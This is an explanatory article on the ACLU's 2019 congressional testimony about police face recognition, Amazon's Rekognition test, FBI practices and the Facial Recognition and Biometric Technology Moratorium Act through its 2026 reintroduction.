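# The ACLU's congressional testimony on face recognition and the federal moratorium bill

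## Face recognition, the ACLU and Congress before 2019

Face recognition is software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify a person or confirm an identity. The FBI has offered national face searches to police since 2011, but Congress has never passed a general law on the technology. Since July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has asked for a federal moratorium, a halt on use until Congress decides which uses, if any, to allow. The ACLU made that request to a House committee in May 2019, and since 2020 it has endorsed a bill that would impose a moratorium.

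The ACLU is a private organisation that defends constitutional rights in courts, legislatures and local campaigns. It counted more than three million members, activists and supporters when Guliani (2019) presented its case to the House in *Statement of Neema Singh Guliani*. Guliani worked in the ACLU's Washington Legislative Office, which deals with Congress. In May 2017 the ACLU's Vermont affiliate wrote to the state's motor vehicles commissioner about face searches of driving licence photos, and within days the governor suspended the programme. Another affiliate, the ACLU of Northern California, ran the test behind the national demand for a moratorium.

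### Matches, thresholds and errors

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) divides face recognition into three steps. The software first detects a face in an image. It then extracts features from the face and turns them into a mathematical template. Finally, it compares that template with one or more stored templates and produces a similarity score for each pair.

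Someone has to choose a confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. The software can still report a match between images of two different people (a false match) or fail to report one between two images of the same person (a missed match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed matches. No threshold eliminates both errors, and the right one depends on the consequences of a mistake.

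Accuracy also depends on how many comparisons the software makes. One-to-one verification compares two images to check whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many search compares one face with every face in a database to identify the person. Brian Martin, research director at MorphoTrust, a company that supplied face recognition to the FBI, explained the difference at a 2012 Senate hearing. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2014), he said the best software had 99.7 percent success in recognising that two good photos showed the same person, with a mistake about once in 1,000 times. Those figures were for verification. He said a search is like performing many verifications in a row, each with its own chance of error.

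An error rate of one in 1,000 is tolerable for a phone, but at that rate, comparing one face against 25,000 photos would produce 25 false matches on average. A search therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a phone does. Martin added that there is "almost always a human in the loop" to check the results.

### The Rekognition test of July 2018

Rekognition is a face recognition service that Amazon sells through its cloud business. On 26 July 2018, Jacob Snow, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, described the affiliate's test of it in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The affiliate built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it with public photos of every sitting member of the House and Senate. It used Amazon's default match settings and paid $12.33 for the test. The software matched 28 members with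 photos of other people. An independent expert verified the results, according to the ACLU's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018).

Snow does not say how many members were tested. In Amazon's reply, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), Matt Wood, who ran deep learning at Amazon Web Services, counted 28 incorrect matches out of 535. The two chambers have 535 voting seats in total, and a few vacancies would barely change the proportion.

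The test produced 28 errors among 535 members, a rate of 5.2 percent per person, so about one member in 19 was wrongly matched to somebody with an arrest record. It compared each face with 25,000 photos, making 13,375,000 comparisons, so the error rate per comparison was roughly one in 478,000 (counting one false match for each member flagged). If *p* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* is the size of the database, the chance that a search produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *N* times *p* when the result is small. Here, 25,000 times two in a million gives about 5 percent.

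By the same formula, a larger database produces more false matches. At the same error rate, one search of 30 million photos, roughly the number the FBI held by 2015, would return more than 60 false matches.

Snow also reported that people of colour accounted for nearly 40 percent of the false matches but 20 percent of Congress. The 20 percent is the ACLU's own figure, though Comparitech, a consumer technology site that later repeated the test, also put the share at about one-fifth. On those percentages, the software falsely matched roughly one in ten members of colour, compared with one in 25 of the rest. If errors were unrelated to race, a share as high as 40 percent would occur in only one or two of every hundred such tests. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the test cannot distinguish between two others. The software may have been worse at telling darker-skinned faces apart,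 as Snow argued from earlier academic research, or the arrest photos may have included a disproportionate number of people of colour, and so more lookalikes for those members. Snow gives no racial breakdown of the photos. Either cause would matter to someone whose photo police search against a real mugshot database.

Amazon objected to the test's confidence threshold, which was the default of 80 percent. A company spokesperson told reporters that this was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but not for identifying individuals. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), the spokesperson said Amazon guided customers to 95 percent or higher for police work. In his post, Wood recommended 99 percent and reported that Amazon had rerun the test against a collection of faces 30 times larger and that the misidentification rate had "dropped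 to zero".

The affiliate answered twice. In its first reply, the ACLU pointed out that 80 percent was Amazon's own setting, that Amazon did not ask customers what they meant to use Rekognition for, and that Amazon's website used 80 percent in an example of verifying people by their faces. Snow also argued that a different threshold "doesn't change the danger" and might make it worse. His unstated reasoning was presumably that more accurate software is a better tool for tracking protesters and immigrants. In the second reply, the ACLU (2018) noted that Amazon's figure had gone from 80 to 95 to 99 percent within 48 hours. It also cited a June 2017 blog post in which Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, showed readers how to search arrest photos with Rekognition at a threshold of 85 percent.

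Amazon was right that a higher threshold reduces false matches. When Comparitech repeated the test with American and British politicians, it found no false matches at 95 percent, though 12 politicians, six of them not white, were misidentified at 90 percent or higher. But a stricter threshold also misses more true matches, so the false match rate alone doesn't measure accuracy. The ACLU had better evidence about how police would use the product, because Amazon's published instructions for searching mugshots used a threshold lower than both of those it now recommended.

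The test had political force because its subjects were members of Congress. Representatives Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, both among the 28, wrote to Amazon's chief executive the same day to demand a meeting. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Luis Gutiérrez and Mark DeSaulnier, who were also among the 28, sent questions of their own. The affiliate had run the test, and Guliani, of the Washington office, responded to it that morning by calling for a federal moratorium on face surveillance. In a separate statement, the ACLU also asked for a halt to its use in immigration enforcement, after a report that Amazon had pitched Rekognition to Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

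### What Congress had already heard

Congress had considered face recognition before. On 18 July 2012, Senator Al Franken, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's privacy subcommittee, opened a hearing on the technology by noting that no law regulated its use by police. He compared this to wiretapping before 1968, when Congress first required warrants for it.

The FBI was then running a pilot that let a few states search its mugshots, about 12.8 million photos. Jerome Pender, an FBI official, gave the senators a series of assurances:

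- The searchable database would hold only criminal mugshots, with nothing from social media or surveillance cameras.
- Police would treat results as investigative leads and never as positive identifications.
- The FBI would update its privacy impact assessment, a public document that federal agencies must produce for systems holding personal data. The existing one dated from 2008.
- Local agencies would audit their own use every year, and FBI auditors would check them every three years, with penalties up to criminal prosecution.

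Franken pressed Pender on protests. Pender could not think of a rule that barred the use of face recognition at political events, though he said such use would fall outside the permitted purposes. Franken replied that the FBI's own presentation showed the software picking out people at campaign rallies. Pender also conceded that the FBI had not yet audited any use of face recognition. The audits he described covered criminal records in general, and the FBI was still developing audits for face recognition through the pilot. Guliani later told the House that the FBI had "consistently broken those promises". The transcript supports a slightly weaker charge about audits, since Pender was describing a system that the FBI had only partly built.

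The senators also heard from the other side. Sheriff Larry Amerson, speaking for the National Sheriffs' Association, said the technology would identify fugitives in seconds and stop jails from releasing the wrong prisoner. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, argued that scanning a face in public is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, because people choose to show their faces to others. The ACLU does not appear among the witnesses or in the list of documents submitted for the record. Among other privacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sent Jennifer Lynch to testify, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sent a letter.

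Franken then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine what the FBI had built. GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016) found a far larger operation than the mugshot pilot. The FBI's own database had grown to about 30 million photos of 16.9 million people. A separate FBI unit could search, or ask others to search, visa photos, military records and the driving licence photos of 16 states, and a trial with passport photos was under way. Together these collections held more than 411 million photos, though one person may appear several times. Between August 2011 and December 2015 FBI agents made almost 215,000 requests to search partners' databases, about 36,000 of which included driving licence photos.

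GAO's findings contrast with Pender's assurances. The Justice Department did not approve a new privacy assessment for the mugshot system until September 2015, nearly four years after the pilot began. The FBI had still not audited face searches by police or by its own unit. FBI officials said the system had not been fully operational long enough for an audit. GAO answered that states had been using it since 2011 and that the necessary logs already existed.

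The FBI had tested how often its system found the right person but had never measured how often it brought up the wrong people. The system returns a ranked list of between two and 50 candidates, and it always fills the list, even when nobody in the database is a close match. In tests, the right person appeared somewhere in a list of 50 in 86 percent of searches, just above the required 85 percent. Officials considered the false match rate irrelevant because candidates were only leads for a human to check. GAO disagreed, saying that a detection rate without a false match rate gives an incomplete view of accuracy. It also repeated Lynch's 2012 argument that police might bring in any innocent person on the list for questioning. The test database held only 926,000 photos, about a thirtieth as many as the real one, and a larger database contains more lookalikes.

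GAO made six recommendations. The Justice Department agreed with one, partly agreed with two and rejected three. GAO told Congress that by March 2017 the department and the FBI still disagreed with three and had not fully carried out the others.

That testimony was for a House Oversight Committee hearing on 22 March 2017. The committee's summary, *Committee to Review Law Enforcement’s Policies on Facial Recognition Technology* (2017), reported that photos of about half of American adults were in a face recognition database and that 18 states had agreements to share photos with the FBI. Criticism came from both parties. *FBI facial recognition in spotlight at House oversight hearing*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican, calling the scanning of people who had merely renewed a driving licence "appalling". Gerald Connolly, a Virginia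 Democrat, told the FBI it was on "very shaky legal ground". EFF (2017) again announced Lynch as a witness. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law, who had been Franken's chief counsel at the 2012 hearing, also criticised the licence searches.

By the time of the Rekognition test, members of Congress had known for two years that the FBI was searching hundreds of millions of photos without audits or a measured false match rate. The House Oversight Committee's staff memo *Hearing on “Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)”* (May 2019) still listed six priority recommendations that the FBI had not fully carried out.

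### How a bill advances or expires

Hearings like these inform members and embarrass agencies, but making law requires a bill. After a member introduces one, it is referred to one or more committees according to its subject, and most bills never get past this step. The committee's chair decides whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members debate, amend and vote on the text. A bill normally needs a successful markup before it can reach the floor. In the House, a majority of members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, but they rarely do.

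In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get a vote, and a simple majority usually passes one. In the Senate, a single member can delay a bill, and ending debate on a contested one generally takes 60 of 100 votes. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each.

All of this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years and ends on 3 January of an odd-numbered year. A bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. Its sponsors can introduce the same text again, but it receives a new number and starts over at referral. The current version of the moratorium bill, introduced on 25 September 2026, had 100 days to pass both chambers.

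## The ACLU's testimony to the House Oversight Committee

On 22 May 2019 the House Oversight Committee opened a series of hearings on face recognition, and Guliani testified for the ACLU. In her written statement, Guliani asked the committee to do three things:

- Work to stop law enforcement and immigration agencies from using face recognition until Congress had decided by law which uses, if any, to allow.
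- Use its oversight powers to make public how the FBI, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and other federal agencies used the technology, how accurate their systems were, and whether they told criminal defendants about it.
- Investigate companies that sold face recognition to police, including Amazon and Microsoft.

It is unclear whether the first request covers all law enforcement agencies or only federal ones. It mentions law enforcement in general, but elsewhere in the statement she asked Congress to stop federal agencies. Nearly all of the country's 18,000 or so law enforcement agencies are state or local, so the narrower reading would exclude them.

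The third request stemmed from a complaint that Amazon still would not say which police departments used Rekognition, even after more than 60 members of Congress had sent the company questions. Guliani added that Amazon could not fully audit how customers used the product. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was using it to search more than 300,000 mugshots, sometimes to investigate the alleged shoplifting of goods worth less than $15. On the day of the hearing, Amazon's shareholders voted on a proposal to stop sales to government. Before the hearing ended, Representative Jimmy Gomez told the committee that the proposal had failed.

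Four other witnesses testified. Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law's privacy centre also called for a moratorium on police use. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at the University of the District of Columbia, wanted detailed rules, or a pause if Congress would not write them. Only Cedric Alexander, a former president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, argued against a total halt. No federal agency or vendor testified that day.

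### The Fourth Amendment argument

When police conduct a search in the constitutional sense, they usually need a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause. Guliani relied on three cases in which the Supreme Court applied that rule to new technology:

- In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents outside a house used a thermal camera to detect heat inside. The Court called this a search, because the camera revealed details of the home that agents could otherwise have learned only by entering.
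- In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court considered the rule that lets police search what an arrested person is carrying without a warrant. It refused to extend the rule to the contents of a mobile phone, which holds far more than a pocket does.
- In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained a phone company's records of where a suspect's phone had been. The Court required a warrant, because such records let police reconstruct a person's past movements.

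Guliani argued that face recognition raises the same concerns. Police can use it on photographs to learn whom people associate with and where they have been. With enough cameras (she cited an estimate of 50 million in the United States), they could follow someone to a protest, a doctor or a defence lawyer. People can't avoid this by leaving their faces at home, and searches are so cheap that limited budgets no longer keep police from searching for people who aren't suspected of anything.

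One of her headings reads "Current uses of face recognition violate the Fourth Amendment", but beneath it she wrote, more cautiously, that many common uses "threaten" constitutional rights and that police "may soon" be able to identify people almost instantly from body cameras. Much of her argument therefore concerns what police could do with the technology, rather than what they were known to be doing.

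The precedents also fit some uses better than others. *Carpenter* concerned a long record of one man's movements, whereas a typical FBI search compares a single photo with a database and produces possible names. The *Carpenter* majority also said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. *Kyllo* protected the inside of a home, but people show their faces in the street, as Farahany had told the Senate in 2012. So the argument is strong against tracking people across a network of cameras and much weaker against identifying a robber from one still image. Similarly, Ferguson thought, according to the hearing transcript, that the Court might find a violation where cameras tracked people's movements, if the right case reached it.

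Guliani had better evidence about searches without suspicion. Records from Vermont showed that the US Marshals had requested a search involving a fugitive's girlfriend, whom they did not accuse of any crime. The FBI had requested another because someone had asked gun shop staff "unusual and suspicious" questions. These requests show what agencies asked for when they didn't need a warrant, though they don't settle whether a face search needs one.

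Ferguson told the committee that "the Fourth Amendment will not save us," because courts decide one case at a time and the technology moves faster. Guliani made the same point about *Carpenter*, which was decided about two decades after mobile phones became common. If they were right, a weak constitutional claim was a reason for Congress to legislate, since the courts might never impose the limits the ACLU wanted.

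### Disclosure to defendants

Guliani wrote that no court of appeals had ruled on real-time face recognition or on searches of large databases such as driving licence photos. She attributed this partly to prosecutors not telling defendants about face searches, although *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires them to give the defence any evidence that could help the accused. Defendants cannot challenge a search they don't know about, so judges don't get to rule on it.

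Her main example was Pinellas County, Florida, where the sheriff's office had used face recognition since 2001. The county's public defender reported receiving no information about it as Brady evidence in about 15 years. This doesn't prove that prosecutors broke the rule in any particular case, because a search that points only to the defendant may contain nothing helpful to the defence. But searches often return several candidates, and the others could support a claim of mistaken identity. Garvie described a case from Washington County in which the software gave one person a 90 percent confidence score and another 70 percent, and police charged the second. Searches in Pinellas County very likely produced some results of this kind over 15 years.

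The testimony included two individual cases that illustrate different harms. According to Guliani, police in Colorado wrongly arrested Steve Talley after face recognition mistakenly linked him to surveillance video of a bank robbery, and he spent nearly two months in custody. She cited news reports, including one about his $10 million suit against the Denver police. She did not say what other evidence police had, so her statement cannot show how much the software was to blame.

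A Florida court convicted Willie Lynch of a $50 drug sale after police identified him from a poor photo taken by undercover officers. The software had low confidence in the match, and Lynch complained about being unable to obtain key details about its reliability. Guliani did not claim that he was innocent. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court had already upheld the conviction because Lynch could not show that the other photos the search returned looked like him. He had never seen those photos, a problem similar to the one Guliani described.

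Representative Eleanor Holmes Norton asked how a face recognition error differed from an eyewitness's mistake. Guliani answered that a defence lawyer can ask a witness how far away they stood or whether they had been drinking. Nobody can cross-examine an algorithm, and Garvie said vendors treat its workings as a trade secret.

### Unequal errors and unequal policing

Guliani made two arguments about race, only one of which depends on the software making mistakes. The first was that face recognition is less accurate for some groups. She cited 2012 research in which Brendan Klare and colleagues, including an FBI expert, found that leading algorithms performed worse on African Americans and women. She also cited work by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who found that Rekognition mistook darker-skinned women for men 31 percent of the time.

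The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing someone's sex from a photo is a different task from identifying them. The International Biometrics + Identity Association, a trade group, made this objection in a paper printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *About Face* (2020), the record of a July 2019 hearing. The group also said that the best verification algorithms were often most accurate on black women. But Charles Romine of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these algorithms, was more guarded before the Oversight Committee on 4 June. According to the hearing transcript, he said NIST could still detect differences by race, sex and age but had not yet established whether they were significant.

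Guliani's second argument would hold even if the algorithm made no errors. Police stop and arrest black people more often, so they are likely to search for black faces more often. African Americans made up 27 percent of people arrested in 2016, about double their share of the population. Those arrests also add mugshots to the databases that police search. Garvie added that police in San Diego had searched for African American faces up to two and a half times as often as for other people's.

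The two arguments lead to different remedies. Better software could resolve the first, and Buolamwini said her moratorium should last until scientific evidence showed that the technology was mature. The second would apply even if the software were accurate. Guliani's moratorium would end only when Congress legislated, so members could decide that some uses are unacceptable however well the software works.

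Representative William Lacy Clay, one of the 28 members Rekognition falsely matched, asked whether the ACLU had shared the test's method and data. Guliani replied that a Stanford professor had verified the results, but that the ACLU had withheld the mugshots to protect the privacy of the people in them. That was a reasonable ground for withholding them, but it meant that Amazon and other critics could not repeat the test on the same photos or check their racial makeup.

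### The British "95 percent inaccuracy rate"

Guliani told the committee of a British study with "a 95 percent inaccuracy rate". Earlier in the hearing, Buolamwini had given a figure of over 90 percent for police trials in the United Kingdom and cited a report by the British privacy group Big Brother Watch, which found that more than 2,400 innocent people had been misidentified.

The 95 percent error rate almost certainly refers to alerts, in which the software reported that a passer-by matched someone on a police watch list. A listener could easily conclude that it refers to everyone scanned. In that case, 2,400 errors would mean that only about 2,500 people had walked past the cameras, which is implausible for trials on public crowds.

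Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on the watch list. The software correctly flags 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 285 other people. Then 95 percent of its 300 alerts are wrong, even though it misidentifies fewer than three in every thousand people who are not on the list.

The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If 2,000 of the 100,000 people were on the list, the same software with the same error rates would correctly flag 1,500 people and wrongly flag about 279, so only 16 percent of alerts would be wrong.

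Both measures matter. An officer who stopped everyone the software flagged in the first crowd would stop 19 innocent people for each wanted one, so the British figure was a serious warning about scanning crowds. But "inaccuracy rate" was a misleading name for it. It is also weak evidence about the FBI's searches, which start with a single photo rather than a crowd.

### A "time out" or rules for proper use

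Jim Jordan of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican, asked the most forceful questions. He asked who had allowed the FBI to search the driving licence photos of about 18 states. Guliani said that officials had made the agreements without votes in state legislatures, and that licence holders were mostly unaware of them. "It is time for a time out," Jordan said. He feared what a biased FBI agent might do with such a system and recalled the tax agency's targeting of groups for their political beliefs.

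Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, told the witnesses they had found the "sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together" and called for legislation. The chairman, Elijah Cummings, a Maryland Democrat, also expected a bill, but he noted that the agreement left open whether to impose "an all-out moratorium" while Congress worked on the details. Cummings had a personal interest in the subject because he had joined the 2015 Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, and Geofeedia, a surveillance company, had boasted that police ran protest photos from social media through face recognition to find people with outstanding warrants.

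Harley Rouda, a California Democrat, preferred to write rules for proper use. He said bad actors would use the technology whatever Congress prohibited. This argument works better against an outright ban on the software than against limits on police, who are easier to regulate than criminals. Guliani told him that some uses would call for a flat ban, including real-time tracking and identifying people at protests. She said that for other uses, Congress needed facts it did not yet have.

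Alexander, a police officer for 40 years, made the fullest case against a total moratorium. He blamed careless use, saying that companies sold departments software that officers did not understand, and that departments used it without training, policies or public explanation. He proposed setting standards and holding both vendors and police to them. He also argued that a complete halt would give up whatever benefits the technology had while the country still faced threats.

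Cummings replied that the product itself was defective, and Buolamwini said that the good uses were hypothetical while the errors were real. Alexander's argument was weak on this point because he cited no case that face recognition had solved and called its usefulness "a reasonable assumption". By the end he had softened, saying that he would still prefer no moratorium but that Congress should consider a pause if the problems were as serious as the other witnesses believed.

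Ferguson offered the most detailed alternative. He would ban face surveillance, meaning scanning people without individual suspicion, for ordinary police work. For targeted searches he proposed a standard of "probable cause plus", modelled on the federal wiretap law. Police would have to swear that they had probable cause, show that they had taken care to limit collecting other people's faces, and document the search. Representative Rashida Tlaib asked whether this would slow urgent investigations. Ferguson doubted it, because judges can now approve warrants on a tablet.

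Guliani had already explained why she thought warrants were insufficient. Laurence Benner studied drug warrants in San Diego and found that 98 percent of those for cocaine targeted black or Hispanic residents. A judge's approval may protect individuals from baseless searches without changing whom police choose to investigate.

In practice, the two proposals differ in how much Congress must agree on first. To adopt Ferguson's standard, members must settle which searches to allow and on what evidence. A moratorium also needs legislation, unless agencies stop voluntarily, but members can vote for one without agreeing on what should follow. However, a moratorium also stops useful searches until Congress agrees on which to allow.

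### The agencies' answers

On 4 June, Kimberly Del Greco, a deputy assistant director of the FBI, told the committee that 21 states now ran searches of licence photos for the bureau. An elected official had signed the agreement in only one of them, Illinois. She said the agreements were based on state laws and on a federal law that lets states share licence records with police. When Cummings pressed her, she confirmed the state laws predated the FBI's programme. The searches therefore had some legal basis, but Jordan was largely right that no legislature had voted for them.

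Del Greco's answers on disclosure supported Guliani. When Clay asked how often the FBI had told defendants about a face search, she replied, according to the transcript, "I don't believe that is part of the process." She said prosecutors decided case by case whether to tell the defence about other candidates. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez asked twice whether the FBI ever obtained a warrant before using face recognition. Del Greco did not say that it had, answering instead that police had collected the mugshots through arrests and that the FBI did no real-time searching.

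Del Greco contradicted the ACLU on one point. Guliani had repeated a report that the FBI was testing Amazon's Rekognition software, but Del Greco said that, to the best of her knowledge, the bureau had no such pilot and no contract with Amazon for the software. She also denied that the FBI had used face recognition at or near protests.

Del Greco credited the technology with helping to catch a terrorist in Boston, a paedophile who had evaded police for 20 years and a murder suspect on the Ten Most Wanted list. Alexander's testimony included no concrete successes like these. But the FBI kept no count of how many arrests or convictions followed from the 152,500 searches of its mugshot system between the 2017 fiscal year and April 2019. Del Greco said she knew of no innocent person arrested because of a search, but without those records, her answer was weak evidence that it had never happened.

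The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, described a different use. Austin Gould, an assistant administrator, said the agency planned one-to-one verification for most travellers, in which a camera at the checkpoint would compare a passenger's face with the photo on their identity card. For international travellers and members of its PreCheck programme, the camera system would compare the face with a gallery of stored photos. He said the TSA would not use the system for law enforcement and that anyone could choose a manual check instead.

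Members doubted that passengers were entirely free to decline face scans. The TSA kept no count of people who declined, and its announcements at the Atlanta pilot were only in English. Guliani had told the committee in May that she once found it difficult to opt out of an airport face scan. Gould said the programme's authority came from a 2001 law that requires the TSA to identify passengers. Meadows replied that Congress had not envisioned face recognition when it passed that law, and advised him to stop the pilot until he could show clearer authority.

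Cummings also entered into the record a letter from a coalition, including the ACLU and the NAACP, that called for a federal moratorium.

On 10 July the House Homeland Security Committee questioned the TSA, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service. Its chairman, Bennie Thompson, cited the Rekognition test in his opening statement. The committee's published list of hearing documents includes no separate statement from the ACLU, but it does include a letter from privacy and civil liberties groups asking Congress to suspend the Department of Homeland Security's use of face recognition on the general public. A *Washington Post* article in the same record quotes Guliani on the theft of travellers' photos from a border agency subcontractor. She said the best way to avoid such breaches was not to collect and keep the data.

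## The moratorium bill and the arguments over it

Thirteen months after Guliani testified, Democrats in both chambers introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which went further than the moratorium she had requested. The bill would ban face recognition and similar technology throughout the federal government until Congress authorised particular uses. It would also withhold a federal policing grant from states and cities that did not adopt a similar ban. Common Dreams (2020) reported that the ACLU was among the bill's backers.

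### What the federal ban covers

The most recent version with a published bill number is the U.S. Senate's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023*. Under this bill, no federal agency or official could "acquire, possess, access, or use" a biometric surveillance system in the United States. The bill defines such a system as any software that performs face recognition, or another kind of remote biometric recognition, live or on a recording or photograph. It counts contractors and subcontractors as officials.

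The bill would also bar agencies from using information from a system that someone else operates. Without that clause, the FBI could shut down its own software and ask a state police force or a private company to run the same searches.

The bill's definitions cover much more than matching faces to names. They include software that logs features of a person's face, head or body to infer emotions, associations, activities or location. A camera system used to infer whether a traveller was nervous would therefore fall under the ban even if it never identified the traveller. The bill also covers recognition based on voice, gait or any other "immutable characteristic ascertained from a distance".

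The bill does not exempt one-to-one verification. Its definition of voice recognition refers to "identifying or verifying" a person, while its definition of face recognition refers only to identifying. But the face recognition definition also includes "capturing information about an individual" from the face, which is broad enough to cover the TSA's checkpoint cameras. It would probably also cover software that, according to the Congressional Research Service, two agencies tested for access to a government website. The software compares an applicant's live image with the photo on their identity document before granting access. A court might decide that a person who submits their own photo is not under "surveillance", but nothing in the bill's text states this.

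The bill has only a few exceptions:

- Fingerprints and palm prints fall outside the definition.
- NIST may still test and research systems in commercial use. The bill gives no other agency this permission.
- The ban applies only inside the United States, including airports, ports of entry and border zones, so it leaves military use abroad alone.

The bill has no exception for emergencies, missing children or searches with a warrant. An FBI agent who met Ferguson's "probable cause plus" standard would still break the law by running a face search.

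A separate provision bars federal law enforcement agencies from spending federal money to buy or use these systems, and bars all agencies from using unallocated funds for them. Unlike the main ban, this provision has no exception for uses that Congress later authorises, so a later act authorising a use would also have to permit spending on it.

### How Congress could lift the ban

The ban does not apply to an activity that an act of Congress explicitly authorises. That act would have to set out, "with particularity":

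- who may use the system, which biometric they may use, for what purposes, and which uses remain prohibited
- rules for keeping, sharing and accessing the information, with audit trails
- audits of accuracy, minimum accuracy rates, and accuracy rates by gender, skin colour and age
- strong safeguards for fair legal procedure, privacy, speech and association, and for equal treatment regardless of race, gender or religion
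- ways of making sure that agencies comply.

The 2001 law that the TSA cited in 2019 would fail this test, because it requires the agency to identify passengers but does not set rules for face recognition. The list's most important practical effect is probably to stop agencies from relying on such general laws. A future Congress could still override the list by passing a looser authorisation.

The bill sets no expiry date and no deadline for Congress to write rules. The usual complaint is that this makes it an indefinite ban, which is how Vice's *Congress Introduces a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition Indefinitely* describes it. Supporters have used similar language. Fight for the Future's *IT'S BACK* (2021) says the bill would "effectively ban" police use, and the sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Joins Colleagues In Introducing Bicameral Legislation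 to Ban Government Use* (2020), has "ban" in its title.

The moratorium can fairly be called indefinite but not permanent, since it has no expiry date but Congress could lift it. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators can usually block limits on face recognition, which lets agencies keep using it, but under the moratorium the same number could usually block a law allowing it again. An expiry date would weaken the pressure on agencies to accept rules, since they could wait for the ban to end. Without one, however, even widely supported uses could remain illegal for years because Congress was deadlocked over something else.

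### Evidence, lawsuits and penalties

The bill would bar the federal government from using information obtained in violation of the ban in any criminal, civil or administrative proceeding or investigation, except one about the violation itself. Because this rule restricts only the government, a defendant could presumably still introduce the results of an unlawful search that had pointed to someone else. This matters because searches often return several candidates.

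The bill also creates a private right of action, so anyone harmed by a violation could sue for actual damages, punitive damages, legal fees and a court order to stop the practice. The bill sets no minimum payment, so a person whom an agency scanned once at an airport might have trouble proving a loss worth suing over, while a wrongly arrested person would have a much larger claim.

State attorneys general could sue on behalf of residents, even if no resident had discovered a search or found a lawyer. That would help with the problem Guliani had described, that people cannot challenge searches they don't know about, though an attorney general would also need a way to find out about them. Officials who broke the ban could face retraining, suspension or dismissal.

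### How the rules would affect one police department

The bill would restrict local police through a condition on federal grants, probably because Congress has limited power to give orders to state governments. The grants come from the Byrne programme, the Justice Department's main source of general funding for state and local law enforcement. To remain eligible, a state or local government would have to comply with a law or policy "substantially similar" to the federal ban.

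A hypothetical city police department has a budget of $100 million, including $250,000 a year in federal Byrne grants. It owns face recognition software and sometimes asks the FBI to run a search. In this example, the bill becomes law in December 2026.

From that day, the FBI could no longer run searches for the department or use a match the department had found, but the department could keep using its own software. The grant condition would start with the next fiscal year, presumably the federal one, on 1 October 2027. To keep the money, the city would have to stop using the software and stop asking the state police to search on its behalf. A written police policy might be enough, because the bill accepts a policy as well as a law, but the department would have to follow it. The city would not have to let residents sue, because the condition covers only the ban, not its enforcement.

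If the city refused, it would lose $250,000, or 0.25 percent of the police budget, and could keep running face recognition searches. Local prosecutors could still rely on the results. The bill's private right of action applies only to the federal government, so a resident wrongly arrested by city police would have to sue the city under existing civil rights law. A department that depended more on the grant would face stronger pressure.

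The bill leaves stricter local laws in place. Portland, for example, bans both private and government use of face recognition in public spaces (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). The bill does not override weaker state or local laws either, but a government with a weaker law would probably lose the grant.

### Four versions, almost the same text

Sponsors have introduced the bill in four different Congresses:

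- **25 June 2020:** H.R. 7356 in the House and S. 4084 in the Senate. Pramila Jayapal of Washington led in the House and Ed Markey of Massachusetts in the Senate. ProPublica's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020) lists 17 House cosponsors, all Democrats.
- **15 June 2021:** H.R. 3907 and S. 2052. The House bill had 16 cosponsors, again all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021* (2021). Jeff Merkley, Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden joined Markey in the Senate.
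- **7 March 2023:** H.R. 1404 and S. 681, with the same five senators.
- **25 September 2026:** Markey and Merkley introduced the Senate bill, with Wyden and Warren as cosponsors. Jayapal, Rashida Tlaib and Ayanna Pressley introduced the House bill, and at least six other members cosponsored it.

The bill's wording has barely changed between versions. The official summaries of the 2020 and 2021 House bills describe the central ban in identical terms. The U.S. Senate's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021* uses "Federal Government" in its definition of a federal official. The 2023 text uses "United States Government" instead, which makes no practical difference. The 2023 House and Senate texts match.

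IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) describes the latest version as having all the main provisions of the earlier ones: the federal ban, the spending and grant rules, the exclusion of evidence, and suits by individuals and state attorneys general. The sponsors' reasons have changed more than the bill has. In 2026 they stressed a mobile face recognition app that ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use, and some of them had already proposed a narrower ban covering those two agencies in February.

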